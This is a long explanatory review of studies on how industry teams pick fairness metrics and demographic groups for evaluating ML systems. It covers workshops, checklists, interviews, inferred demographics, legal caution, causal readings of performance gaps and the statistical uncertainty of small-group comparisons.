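Several participants wanted to start with the most severe harms, but they had no measurements of severity and would have had to guess. An applied scientist suggested multiplying each harm's rating by the percentage of users in the affected group. Under that rule, a harm rated 9 out of 10 that affects 2% of users scores 18, while a harm rated 1 that affects 40% scores 40. Small groups would tend to come last even when the system treats them worst. A participant on another team raised this problem but had no answer.

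Three of the seven teams considered how easily they could fix a gap. The text-prediction team could quickly improve its service for British English, but speakers of British English are unlikely to be the people it serves worst. Teams also considered publicity. A chatbot developer wanted to catch offensive replies before a user's complaint went viral, and one participant ranked speakers of African American language fairly high partly because of the risk of bad publicity. Bad publicity can help a marginalized group in this way, but it does little for people who cannot attract attention online.

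Commercial priorities affected the choice of groups as well as the choice of metric. Participants on almost every team said that their companies released products by market tier. A language product might start with English in the United States and Canada, then move through languages in Tiers 1, 2 and 3, mostly in order of business opportunity. Participants said that launches did not appear to depend on disaggregated evaluations, although a team could in theory use the schedule to check the system carefully in one market before moving to the next. Madaio and colleagues warn that if evaluations follow the release schedule, teams will evaluate groups in the least profitable markets last.

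Expansion also makes it harder to choose the groups. Someone who knows which dialects carry a stigma in the United States may not know which do in Indonesia. One product manager, whose team had to support many places at once, described the pressure to ship as having the gas pedal "to the metal". Another admitted having no expertise in most of the languages their product covered.

Attention to customers can also help. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found reports of teams investing more in responsible AI once customers asked for it, for example in explaining how their models work. A bank that insists on seeing error rates by group may get them from a vendor that would not otherwise have calculated them. In the fraud case, the difficulty was that only the customer could choose the metric,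 and the people at risk were not the customer.

### Data about the wrong people

Even a team that agreed on which groups to compare might lack the demographic data to do so. Privacy rules restricted the collection of this data, and some teams would have had to make substantial changes to their engineering or data-sharing policies to collect it because of their agreements with customers. A member of the résumé team called access to realistic data its hardest fairness problem.

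Three teams discussed using data from their own companies, for example by asking employees to volunteer demographic information. This would supply group labels, but employees of a technology company probably write more alike than its users do, whatever their race or sex. A text-prediction system could therefore show almost no gap between groups of employees and a large one between the same groups among the public. One participant made a similar point, saying the data would come from people who "type like us".

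Collecting better data costs money, and several teams said they needed evidence of a disparity to persuade managers to fund the evaluation that would produce that evidence. The résumé team wanted to show managers a case study in which another team had measured a gap, collected more data, adjusted its training and closed the gap, but none of its members had one available.

Some participants asked for a company-wide list of groups that every team would have to consider. The choice of groups would then depend less on who was present. Madaio and colleagues doubt that such a list would reflect the needs of marginalized groups, because the company would draw it up with the same commercial priorities.

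### Real teams in meetings that researchers arranged

The workshops provide stronger evidence about the obstacles teams face than about the choices they make. Participants knew their own products, and the contracts, privacy rules and missing budgets they described were real. But researchers convened the meetings, set the agenda and prompted teams to consider things they might otherwise have ignored. The workshops did not cover mitigation, and the study ends with plans, without reporting whether any team carried one out. A team might have improved a poor plan after seeing the first results, or dropped a good one soon after the workshop. The study therefore cannot show a case of ritual reporting or of model change.

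The least interested teams probably did not take part in the workshops. Three of the ten teams gave interviews but declined to join them, and a participant from one of these teams said that such evaluations were very hard to prioritize without clear support and funding.

Colleagues may also hold back in front of each other. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) had three corporate teams and a group of activists play a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary AI products, then interviewed the players individually. Several said they could speak freely because the products were hypothetical. One recalled that in earlier ethics training, people became defensive as soon as the discussion turned to their own projects. Some said they avoided certain subjects in front of managers, although the one team that played with its manager reported no such problem.

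Madaio's participants were discussing their own products, and four of the seven teams had a technical manager on the call. If the card players' experience is typical, they may have kept some doubts to themselves. But researchers often can't get more than arranged meetings. Many of the teams that Widder and colleagues approached were reluctant to give them access because the work was sensitive. Of the 161 studies in the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, 106 used interviews and 26 used workshops, but only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers study people where they work. Madaio and colleagues call for research on organizations that require these evaluations. Lenders with long-running fairness programs are one place to do that research, and *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) includes an interview question on whether fairness staff act as "guides, gates, or partners".

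### A checklist and the fear of box-ticking

If planning stops when the researcher leaves, a company could try to make it routine. Madaio, Stark and colleagues had already developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, described in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They knew that airline pilots had skipped or bundled items on checklists written without pilots' involvement, so they asked practitioners to criticize a draft. They held 14 interviews and two rounds of workshops. The second round had 19 workshops but only 21 participants, so nearly all of these workshops were conversations with one person, and the study is closer to interview research than to observation of teams.

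Participants said that fairness work depended mainly on individuals who cared about it. Teams discovered problems when an engineer happened to notice one or when colleagues who sat near each other started talking. One participant felt that the only way to raise a concern was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". People worried about being labeled troublemakers and harming their careers. A designer described a panel at which senior staff told junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about the effect on their careers.

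A checklist could make raising a concern less personal, because an employee would only be following the process. Participants had seen this happen with accessibility, which means making products usable by people with disabilities. One recalled that accessibility problems didn't delay products in the past, but "now they definitely block shipping". That change took more than a checklist, and participants thought a fairness checklist would work only if leaders made fairness a priority, which depends on company-wide incentives and authority.

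Participants also feared that teams would tick the boxes and stop thinking. One compared the checklist to security checklists, which had led people to believe that their software was safe when it wasn't. Another warned that teams could easily game any item that required them to meet a certain number. The final checklist therefore contains no thresholds. Teams using it are expected to "define fairness criteria" and to "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms.

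Leaving out thresholds prevents teams from gaming them, but it also allows a team to discuss an impact ratio of 0.6 at length, tick the item and release the product. To block a release, the company would have to add its own limit and name someone to enforce it. Participants also said that their teams tracked revenue, speed and performance after launch but not fairness, even where they had assessed fairness beforehand. A disparity that appeared later could therefore go unnoticed.

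Reliance on lone advocates may have decreased since 2020. Deng and colleagues find that studies from 2023 onward more often describe formal procedures and dedicated staff, though time and people are still in short supply.

### Fitting the checklist to a product

The checklist's designers expected teams to adapt it but did not specify how. For *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organizations, for about an hour each, to study what adapting it would involve. Participants edited the checklist while thinking aloud and drew storyboards of how their teams would use it. Only three of the 13 had used this checklist before, so most were describing what they would do. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues overstate the evidence by saying that the study observed practitioners actively customizing the checklist and integrating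 it into their workflows. The three Madaio studies also share several researchers, who recruited partly through their own networks, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Teams first considered how to change the checklist's content. A healthcare team might add items on patient privacy law, and others wanted to delete irrelevant stages or regroup the items by theme. Teams then had to fit the checklist into their existing routines. One participant would have added it to the privacy review to avoid "review fatigue", but fairness could easily be overlooked there. Others wanted it in their project management software, which suits tasks that a team finishes once better than questions it has to revisit.

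Product teams also had to turn each item into a specific task. One item is the question of whom the system will give power to or take power from. One participant loved this question but expected colleagues to respond, "Well, what do I do about that?" A team might decide to compare error rates for two particular groups by a certain date, but choosing such a task requires knowledge of both the product and the people it affects. Participants doubted that their teams had the skills or the time.

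The effort could be useful in itself. A data science manager who had used a different ethics checklist said their team had discussed early in a project whether the model should include race or gender. When someone later asked why those columns were there, the team could point to that discussion and explain that it needed them to measure the effect on each group. A similar conversation might have helped the participants in the tutoring exercise who removed or ignored such columns.

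Participants generally expected a product or project manager to adapt the checklist. They were much less sure who would judge whether an item was complete, or who could stop a product after an assessment found a disparity. One participant wondered whether that should be a senior manager or someone with expertise in fairness. Several wanted an approver with such expertise, but most said neither their team nor their organization had anyone qualified.

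## Interviews and surveys on how practitioners choose metrics and groups

Interviews and surveys reach more companies than workshops do, including some that would never let researchers observe a planning meeting. They record what practitioners say they do, which researchers can rarely check against a team's code or release decisions. The first large study of this kind, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), is still the usual point of comparison. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 people who worked on machine-learning products.

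### What has changed since 2019

In the 2019 study's survey, only about 16 of the roughly 70 respondents asked clearly agreed that their team had fairness metrics or performance targets. When asked how much their team prioritized fairness, 36% of respondents chose "not at all" and 21% chose "a lot" or "a great deal".

Teams often learned about serious problems from customer complaints or the press. One image-captioning team instead found a problem through a test set it had designed to look for particular biases. Its software often labeled female doctors as nurses, and the team traced the errors to imbalances in the training data. Some interviewees wanted metrics mainly to convince colleagues that a problem existed. A manager working on translation said a hundred examples of the same failure would make it much easier to get people to accept the problem and solve it.

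Industry practice in 2019 was probably worse than what Holstein and colleagues found, because their interviewees likely cared more about fairness than most practitioners did. They recruited some from teams whose products had already made the news for bias, and many interviewees worked on fairness in their own time.

Deng and colleagues report in their 2026 review that studies before 2022 consistently found practitioners had little familiarity with fairness toolkits, and many participants had never tested for fairness at all. From 2023 onward, more participants used the toolkits at work and described regular testing procedures. Three of the review's authors also worked on the 2019 study.

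Part of this shift may reflect whom researchers chose to interview. One of the later studies that the review cites as evidence of established testing procedures recruited AI fairness specialists, who are the people most likely to have such procedures. The researcher Vaast avoided this problem by returning in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020. The practitioners saw a broad move toward treating AI ethics as important, but their impression of attitudes doesn't show how many tests were run.

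Practitioners' skills have improved less than their awareness. According to the review, interview studies from 2021 to 2025 found that people who wanted to use toolkits often did not understand the difference between disparate impact, which compares selection rates, and equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates. A model can pass one test and fail the other, as the worked example with 1,000 applicants per group showed. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarizes earlier interviews about six well-known toolkits, in which practitioners found them hard to learn.

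Balayn and Gadiraju (2025) interviewed 30 developers for *Harmful Impacts of ML* and found no standard in the developers' concerns or practices. Both researchers also worked on the 2023 checkbox study, which had 30 participants too. The two papers may well describe the same interviews, so it is safer to count them as one sample.

### Metrics written for a single project

A recommender system decides which videos, products or job advertisements to show a user, and in what order. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 people who build these systems at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The interviews took place over three weeks in 2022, so they describe practice from four years ago.

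Ordinary fairness metrics fit recommendation systems badly. Suppose a platform ranks 100 videos, 50 by women and 50 by men, and two of the top ten are by women. If "selected" means appearing anywhere in the list, every video is selected and the impact ratio is 1.0. If it means appearing in the top ten, the selection rates are 4% for women and 16% for men, and the ratio is 0.25. The company also has to decide whether to be fair to creators or to viewers, since a change that gives new creators more exposure may give viewers videos they like less.

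The practitioners first guessed where the data might be unfair, based on their experience with earlier systems, and wrote metrics to check. One described these first metrics as "intuition-based". They tested the model on stored data, released it to users, and then found problems they had not foreseen. By the end of a typical project, they had written more than five new fairness metrics.

Teams have good reason to keep inventing metrics after release, because nobody can fully predict how people will respond to recommendations, and those responses become the data for the next round. Metrics chosen before release would miss anything the team did not foresee. But a team that writes metrics after seeing the data can also stop when it finds one that gives a good result. One participant acknowledged that repeatedly correcting a model with its own users' data risked a kind of confirmation bias.

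Poor documentation made the problem worse. About half of the participants had trouble reusing metrics that colleagues had developed, because they could find the code but not the reasons behind it. Without those reasons, a metric is also hard to challenge. Poor documentation can also hide changes from outsiders, since these practitioners described repeatedly adjusting live models in response to what they found.

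All 11 participants said their company had a fairness team. The team usually became involved only once the model was running with real users, and most participants could decide whether to act on its feedback. One said they would normally remove a single feature if the fairness team asked, but a request that needed a lot of work would call for a broader discussion.

Unlike many of the workshop participants, these engineers had the power to change the model, but they lacked a reason to spend much effort on it. All of them spent 10% of their time or less on fairness, and most were neutral about spending more. Disparities, unlike system failures, did not require an immediate response. The engineers were also wary of using published mitigation methods on a live system, because a large drop in performance would be "a disaster", as one participant put it.

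Under these conditions, practitioners act on a measured gap if the change is easy to make. Removing a feature is one of the easiest changes, but it is often one of the least effective.

### From Fairlearn to accuracy alone

The recommender practitioners worked for some of the richest companies in the world. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* covers a very different sample of 26 people with projects in 23 countries, mostly in teams of four to twelve. The recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so this sample is less likely than most to consist of people who already cared about the subject.

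Only three of the 26 used explicit fairness metrics, such as demographic parity or equalized odds. Twelve did little or no evaluation, and 11 relied on ordinary performance measures. A second table in the paper gives these counts as 2, 8 and 16, so the boundary between the last two categories is uncertain, but by either count at most three used explicit fairness metrics.

Some participants did not distinguish fairness from accuracy. One said that a model for Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. Another had never heard of fairness in this sense. When participants were unfamiliar with the idea, the interviewers gave them a definition and an example, and their answers then improved. The study may therefore overstate how much these people thought about fairness before the interview.

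The makeup of the sample makes the low count less alarming. Many participants had research titles, and several worked in fields such as remote sensing and wireless communication. A model that predicts traffic on different kinds of road may have no groups of people to compare. One participant defined a fairness requirement as consistent predictions across all road types, which is a sensible test of reliability but has little to do with discrimination.

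At the other end of the range, a data science manager in North America used Fairlearn to visualize trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. The manager's team calculated demographic parity, equalized odds, impact ratios and calibration (whether 30% of people with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome in every group). Developers there used oversampling and adjusted thresholds to reduce bias. But the manager said that fairness would be "deprioritized" unless someone explicitly made it a product requirement.

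This one workplace does not fit neatly into either ritual reporting or model change. The metrics could affect the model because developers used them to evaluate and adjust it, but they seem to have had little influence once fairness competed with a deadline. Researchers could reach different conclusions about the company depending on whether they looked only at the tuning, which would suggest care, or only at the release decision, which might suggest ritual reporting.

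The manager's experience was common. When fairness conflicted with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the 26 participants left it out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four put it first. One of those six would deliver on time but tell the supervisor or customer that some fairness problems remained. This gives someone with more authority a chance to object, though it does not change the model.

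### How many companies test for bias

About 16 of 70 respondents had metrics or targets in 2019, five of 31 had a defined fairness process in the 2022 survey by Deng and colleagues, and three of 26 used explicit metrics in the 2025 interviews. Because the questions differed and none of the studies used a random sample of companies, these figures are not evidence of a decline and cannot be used to estimate a percentage for industry as a whole.

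It also matters whether a survey counts employees or companies. Twenty employees of one company may all describe the same testing program, and an employee may say their team does no testing when another team in the company tests every model. The recommender practitioners all worked at companies with a fairness team but did much of the measuring themselves.

Deng and colleagues also cite two surveys from 2024 in which practitioners broadly agreed that their companies had policies or guidelines on responsible AI. A survey that asked only about policies, however, would not show whether companies support fairness testing in practice. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where anti-discrimination or privacy laws already apply, their review describes companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right expertise.

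Public code is no better a basis for estimating toolkit use in industry, because so much of it comes from learners. A useful survey would sample companies and ask each about one particular model, including what happened the last time its metrics looked bad.

### What people outside AI chose

Practitioners' choices are easier to judge when compared with those of people a model might affect. In *I think this is fair*, 26 people without AI expertise assessed a model that rated applicants' credit as good or bad. They worked with a well-known German dataset of 20 features, including age, sex, savings and whether the applicant has a telephone. Each participant decided which features mattered for fairness, matched each with a metric, and set the largest gap they would accept. Together they made 128 pairs of features and metrics.

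| Metric | What it requires | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | The decision stays the same if only this feature changes | 31 |
| Custom definition | Whatever the participant specifies | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal selection rates among people who match on legitimate factors | 18 |
| Consistency | Similar people get similar decisions | 18 |
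| Equalized odds | Equal true and false positive rates | 10 |
| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates | 0 |

None of the 26 participants chose demographic parity, one of the metrics that practitioners and researchers use most. Twenty used different metrics for different features, whereas experts often apply one metric to all features. Many of the custom definitions combined two existing metrics. One, for example, required that changing a person's number of dependents not alter the decision about them, and that creditworthy people have the same chance of a favorable decision in every group.

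Participants often chose counterfactual fairness, which is understandable because it matches a simple idea of discrimination: a woman should get the same answer as she would if she were a man. But the study defined it with all other features held constant, so a company can get a perfect score by deleting the feature being tested, such as sex, from the model. Many practitioners try this fix first. If sex is not an input, changing it cannot alter the output, but the model could still reject more women because of their occupation or working hours.

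The participants' limits were strict. For equalized odds between foreign and other workers, they accepted an average gap of 3.2%, while common expert practice allows 10% and the four-fifths rule allows a ratio 20% below parity. Limits this strict are hard to apply to small samples, such as the 200 people in the test data. If everyone in two groups of 100 had a 70% chance of approval, luck alone would produce a gap of more than 3 percentage points over half the time. The participants also faced no consequences for being strict, since they did not have to reject a useful model or collect more data.

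These results don't establish what the public wants. Twenty-nine of the 30 participants had a university degree, and the researchers excluded four participants from the analysis for focusing on which features the model should use rather than on its results for different groups. No experts did the same exercise, so the comparison with them relies on published research, where using a simple metric may make it easier to compare algorithms. Still, practitioners who choose demographic parity because it is familiar should not assume that the people affected would choose it too.

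### Why the same few groups keep coming up

The lay participants selected about six features each. They most often chose sex and foreign-worker status, with 21 people selecting each, and 20 chose age. Fifteen chose telephone ownership, often because they thought it had nothing to do with repaying a loan. Together, the participants selected every feature except the amount of credit. Researchers using the same dataset usually consider only age, sex and foreign-worker status.

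One reason for the shorter list is that the law defines which kinds of unequal treatment could lead to a lawsuit, so a team that follows it doesn't have to defend its own choice of groups. The list is also practical because the attributes are well known, existing tools and datasets include them, and a manager who wants to know whether a model discriminates will probably ask about them first.

A list of legally protected attributes works less well when the system or the harm is unusual. A technical director interviewed by Holstein and colleagues said people tend to start with attributes such as ethnicity and gender when they should start with the problem. For software that grades writing, the most important comparison might be between native and non-native speakers. Legal protection also varies by product. Yan and colleagues note that US law prohibits racial discrimination in job recommendations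 but not in dating recommendations. A team that takes its groups from the law might check race in the first product and ignore it in the second, although users could be hurt in both.

Recommender practitioners seemed to rely less on the legal list and had the opposite problem of too many groups to check. One complained, "I cannot look through thousands of groups". Combining two sexes, five racial categories, ten age bands and ten regions gives 1,000 intersectional groups and 499,500 possible pairs of groups. If a team tested each of the 1,000 groups against the overall average at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about 50 warnings even if the system treated everyone alike.

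A huge number of users does not solve this. If a platform had a million users spread evenly over the 1,000 groups, and one user in 1,000 clicked on a job advertisement, the average group would produce one click. By chance, about 37% of the groups would produce none and 26% would produce two or more. An analyst could easily mistake this variation for a pattern of exclusion. Real groups differ in size, so the smallest would have even less data.

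Even a large group can have too few people with a particular outcome. An engineer who worked on automated essay scoring told Holstein and colleagues that the team needed examples of African American students with high scores, but such essays were very rare in its data. If 1,000 essays include only 20 with top marks, the true positive rate for top-scoring students depends on those 20. Collecting another 1,000 essays at random would add only about 20. The engineer wanted a way to find suitable schools without first paying people to score every essay.

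Merging small groups gives steadier figures, but it can hide the differences that a disaggregated evaluation is meant to find. Teams therefore have to rely on what they know to decide which differences are plausible and serious enough to check. They may also lack the knowledge to fix a gap they already know about. An image-captioning team had complaints that its product misidentified major celebrities from some countries. The team wanted to add more pictures of them, but nobody on the team knew what the celebrities looked like, so they could not tell whether a picture showed the right person.

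### When a company does not know who belongs to which group

Many companies cannot make even the standard comparisons because they lack demographic data. For example, district policies and the federal student-privacy law, FERPA, often bar companies that sell software to American schools from collecting pupils' race or sex. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 70% of those who answered the question said tools for checking fairness without individual demographic data would be very or extremely useful.

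Privacy is a higher priority than fairness in many companies. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, and privacy came first in all of them. Fairness ranked high in two and lower in the other two. A company that avoids collecting data on race protects people from leaks and misuse, but it also prevents its analysts from discovering that the product works badly for some of those people.

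Some teams tried to use data about places or institutions instead. For example, a company may know that 40% of a school's pupils are Black without knowing which ones. It could then compare results between schools with different populations. One interviewee pointed out that perhaps only the gifted pupils use the product, or only those in remedial classes, and the company may have no way to check. The school's overall figures would then not match the pupils who use the product. The teams that tried this soon gave it up for lack of time and money.

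Another option is to infer each person's group. A team working on automated hiring had a list of names and IP addresses, which give a rough location. The team built a classifier, the "SETHtimator", to estimate sex and ethnicity from this list, but found it buggy and decided not to use it.

The reasoning behind such a tool is simple. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. Suppose also that 2 in every 10,000 Black people live in the applicant's neighborhood, compared with 6 in every 10,000 white people. If name and neighborhood are independent within each racial group, the odds that the applicant is Black are

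(60 ÷ 40) × (2 ÷ 6) = 0.5,

which is a probability of one in three. The name alone suggested that the applicant was probably Black, and the address reversed that.

Errors in these guesses can hide a disparity. Take two groups of equal size with true selection rates of 50% and 30%, so that the impact ratio is 0.60. If the tool puts a random 30% of each group in the other one, the measured rates become

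0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 44%

and

0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 50% = 36%.

The measured ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. Nothing about the company's decisions has changed.

Errors that are not random can instead make the disparity look larger. For example, a lender might approve 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, so the true ratio of Black to white approval rates is 0.60. The tool identifies all the white applicants correctly but labels 30 Black applicants as white because they live in mostly white neighborhoods. These 30 are wealthier than average, and the lender approves 18 of them. The tool therefore counts 68 approvals among 130 "white" applicants and 12 among 70 "Black" applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.33.

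An inferred label can therefore be accurate enough to justify investigating a model further but not to establish whether the model is fair. A team would need to know some people's actual group membership to measure how often the inference tool is wrong and for whom, but teams use these tools because they lack that data.

Asking people directly is better if they are willing to answer. Researchers have proposed encryption methods that would prevent a company from using the answers for anything but audits. Interviewees in 2019 thought the technology would solve at most half the problem, because the company would still have to persuade policymakers and others that the data were secure and that the benefits outweighed the risk of a leak.

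### Do lawyers discourage measurement?

Measuring disparities can create legal risk. If an employer calculates an impact ratio of 0.68 and does nothing, and a rejected applicant later sues, the calculation may help to show that the employer knew about the disparity. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against calculating the ratio unless the law requires it.

Yan and colleagues cite earlier research, including a 2022 study of the algorithmic auditing field by Costanza-Chock and others, in which practitioners were often at odds with legal teams that saw measuring unfairness as a potential liability. The recommender practitioners, however, had overwhelmingly positive opinions of their lawyers, describing them as clear and helpful and comparing them favorably with the fairness teams.

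The two sets of people were most likely talking about different tasks. The recommender practitioners went to the legal team early in a project for permission to use data, and the lawyers told them which features the model could not include. They liked getting a definite answer. One said, "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no'". No one in the interviews similarly praised lawyers for encouraging anyone to measure a disparity. Engineers could appreciate a legal team that refused access to data on race and promptly explained why, even though the refusal made a comparison by race impossible.

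The answers probably also depended on whom the researchers asked. Professional auditors want to measure disparities, so a lawyer who stops them is an obstacle. The engineers spent at most a tenth of their time on fairness, and a lawyer's refusal might even have saved them work. They also met the lawyers at the start of a project, when changes were easy, whereas the fairness team arrived after launch, sometimes with feedback on an outdated design. That timing would have made it hard for the fairness team to be as popular as the lawyers, regardless of its advice.

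Fear of criticizing the employer is a weaker explanation. Some participants worried about revealing confidential information, but they were willing to complain about the fairness team. They may have been more careful about lawyers, but general caution cannot explain such a sharp contrast.

Differences in the law do not explain the difference very well in the recommender interviews. A legal duty to test removes much of the advantage of not knowing the results, so lawyers should be more supportive where one exists. But many of the practitioners' fairness goals had no law behind them, and even where a law applied, they said they had no standard way to meet it.

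The favorable accounts are therefore compatible with the finding about liability. Yan and colleagues did not interview any lawyers, so their study doesn't include direct evidence of what legal teams thought about measurement or how often they prevented it. Legal caution may also affect which disparities companies measure. If a known disparity creates legal risk mainly when a company doesn't fix it, the safest course is to test only the systems the company is prepared to fix. The company would then have a strong record of acting on its metrics but no information about its most difficult systems.

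### Language models and the missing columns

A chatbot's answer does not fit into the table of predictions, outcomes and groups that Fairlearn needs, because it has no single correct version and the relevant group might be the person asking, someone the answer mentions, or everyone who speaks a certain dialect. Teams working on chatbots, web search and image captions already had this problem in 2019, when Holstein and colleagues found that most published metrics dealt with the allocation of resources and were of little use for assessing stereotypes or insults.

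Generative AI has brought the problem to many more teams. According to the review by Deng and colleagues, practitioners struggle to define a fair output because a model can produce an enormous range of answers and it is often unclear which groups they affect. Designers and policy staff also found these systems more opaque than earlier classifiers, which makes it harder for them to contribute to a decision about metrics and groups that engineers should not make alone.

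One way to get a table of results from a chatbot is to send it matched questions and have someone rate the answers. A participant in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* tested a chatbot by asking the same thing about Christians and Muslims, and considered it fair if the results were equal. The comparison then depends heavily on what the rater counts, much as it depends on the choice of metric for a classifier. For example, a chatbot might give 98 useful answers and two offensive ones to 100 questions about Christianity, but refuse 60 of 100 questions about Islam and answer the other 40 well. It treats Muslims slightly better if the rater counts offensive replies (0% for Islam and 2% for Christianity), but much worse if the rater counts useful answers (40% and 98%).

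The wording of the questions also affects the results. The same participant's team rephrased its queries many times because the chatbot's behavior kept changing, then picked the versions on which the chatbot was less sensitive to attributes such as religion. It is unclear from the participant's description whether the team built those versions into the product as instructions, which would be a form of mitigation, or kept them as the test, which would mean it selected questions that the chatbot passed.

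Practitioners who measure harms from language models tend to write their own metrics, as the recommender practitioners did. Yan and colleagues take this finding from a 2025 study led by Emma Harvey. She also co-led the recommender study, so the two findings are not fully independent. Harvey's team proposes modular measurement tools that companies can adapt to their own systems. This would save work, but a company could drop the parts that make its product look bad. Yan and colleagues say it is still an open question how much a team can modify such a tool before it stops providing a common standard.

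## Formal analysis of what a measured gap between groups can show

Readers can misinterpret a metric even when a toolkit calculates it correctly from complete data. A gap between groups may come from the model, from real differences between the groups, from how people came to be included in the dataset, or from chance. Distinguishing between these explanations requires information that the metric does not contain.

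### Why a good model can perform unequally

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, studied this problem with causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. The researchers, most of them at Google, considered six ways in which groups can differ and asked how a model would perform in each case if it predicted as well as the available information allows. Such a model was not guaranteed to perform equally well across groups in any of these cases.

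The simplest case is covariate shift, in which the groups differ in their measured characteristics, but people with the same characteristics have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. Suppose a clinic's model uses a blood test to predict who will fall ill. In both groups, 80% of patients with a high reading and 40% of those with a moderate reading fall ill. The model flags patients whose risk is above 50%, which are those with a high reading.

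| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high reading | 500 | 200 |
| Patients with a moderate reading | 500 | 800 |
| Patients who fall ill | 600 | 480 |
| Ill patients whom the model flags | 400 | 160 |
| True positive rate | 67% | 33% |

The model flags two thirds of the ill patients in group A and one third in group B. Yet it treats patients with the same reading the same way, and no model could predict better from this test. To equalize the true positive rates, the clinic could flag half of group B's patients with moderate readings and none of group A's. A toolkit would record that as an improvement, although patients with the same risk would now get different treatment.

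Equal rates can mislead too. If group B had more clear-cut cases but the model performed worse on each kind of case in that group, the two effects could cancel out.

The appropriate comparison depends on how the groups differ. Under label shift, the outcome is more common in one group, but people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features across groups. A model that does not use group membership then has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate for both groups. The hiring example with 1,000 applicants per group fits this pattern, so equalized odds is a reasonable check there, but a poor one in the clinic example.

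Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a "controlled" evaluation to the usual comparison. In the clinic, an analyst would reweight the whole patient population to match group B's mix of readings, 20% high and 80% moderate, and recalculate the true positive rate. The result is 33%, the same as group B's own rate, so the mix of readings explains the gap. If patients with moderate readings fell ill more often in group B than in group A, some difference would remain.

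Another check is whether group membership still helps to predict the outcome once the analyst knows the model's score. If a score of 40% corresponds to a 40% risk in group A and a 60% risk in group B, the score understates the risk in group B. The researchers also want evaluators to state their causal assumptions, because the choice of what to control for depends on them.

They tested the method on California census records. Measured characteristics explained more of the performance differences between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrollment in public health insurance. For insurance, including race and ethnicity as inputs improved predictions for nearly every group. Many practitioners first try removing those inputs, which in the insurance task would have made the model less accurate for most of the people the removal was meant to protect.

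A bad model can pass a controlled evaluation. For example, one that flags patients by tossing a coin performs equally well for both groups at every reading, so the method only supplements the ordinary comparison. A company can also explain away a gap through its choice of control variables. An explained gap can still matter, because the clinic misses two thirds of the ill patients in group B, which is a good reason to look for a better test.

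### When the data leave people out

All of this assumes that the data represent the people the system will serve. Selection bias violates that assumption. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the people without the outcome in each group, but only 50% of the people with the outcome in one group and 25% in the other.

If those rates applied to an illness that affects 400 of 1,000 people in each group, the records would contain 200 ill people and 480 healthy ones from group A, and 100 ill people and 480 healthy ones from group B. The illness would appear to affect 29% of group A and 17% of group B, when the true figure is 40% in both. A model that learned the apparent rates would look accurate for both groups in any test on the same records. In use, it would underestimate the risk for both groups, especially for group B. Neither a toolkit nor a controlled evaluation can detect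 this without outside knowledge of who is missing from the records.

Missing data do less damage when inclusion in the dataset depends only on characteristics that the model uses. The best model's predictions can then still hold for people outside the dataset, though its average performance will usually change. A company therefore has to know why people are missing, as well as how many.

### How much chance can explain

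Even a representative sample gives only an estimate. For a selection rate p in a group of n people, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

In the hiring example, group B's selection rate is 34%. If we treat group A's rate of 50% as exact, the four-fifths rule requires group B to reach 40%.

| Size of group B | Number selected | 95% interval for the selection rate | Impact ratio |
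|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 21% to 47% | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 5,000 | 1,700 | 33% to 35% | 0.65 to 0.71 |

In both cases a toolkit would report an impact ratio of 0.68. With 5,000 people, a reader can conclude that the ratio is below 0.8, but with 50, the data are compatible with anything from a clear pass to a bad failure. The smaller sample does suggest that a gap exists, because the interval excludes 50%, but not that the gap is large enough to break the rule. The more careful Wilson interval, which the evaluation toolbox *meval* (2025) uses for proportions, runs from 22% to 48% and leads to the same conclusion.

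In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the fixed threshold with a test of whether the gap differs from zero. They split a dataset of criminal defendants at random 20 times, training and testing a model on each split. With a limit of 10 percentage points, one small group counted as unfairly treated in about half of the splits, but their test found no significant gap for that group in any of them. In census data, by contrast, a large group had a gap that was under the 10-point limit but too consistent to be chance.

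Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can detect a disadvantage. A group of 20 would have no successful applicants about 12% of the time by chance.

Statistical significance alone is a poor test for passing a fairness assessment. If a company passes whenever the gap is not significant, one with few records on a group would almost always pass, and would have a reason not to collect more. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* warns that overlapping intervals do not establish equality, and advises treating wide intervals as a sign that the team may need more data. With a very large group, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. A reader needs the size of the gap, its confidence interval, and a justified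 limit to compare them with.

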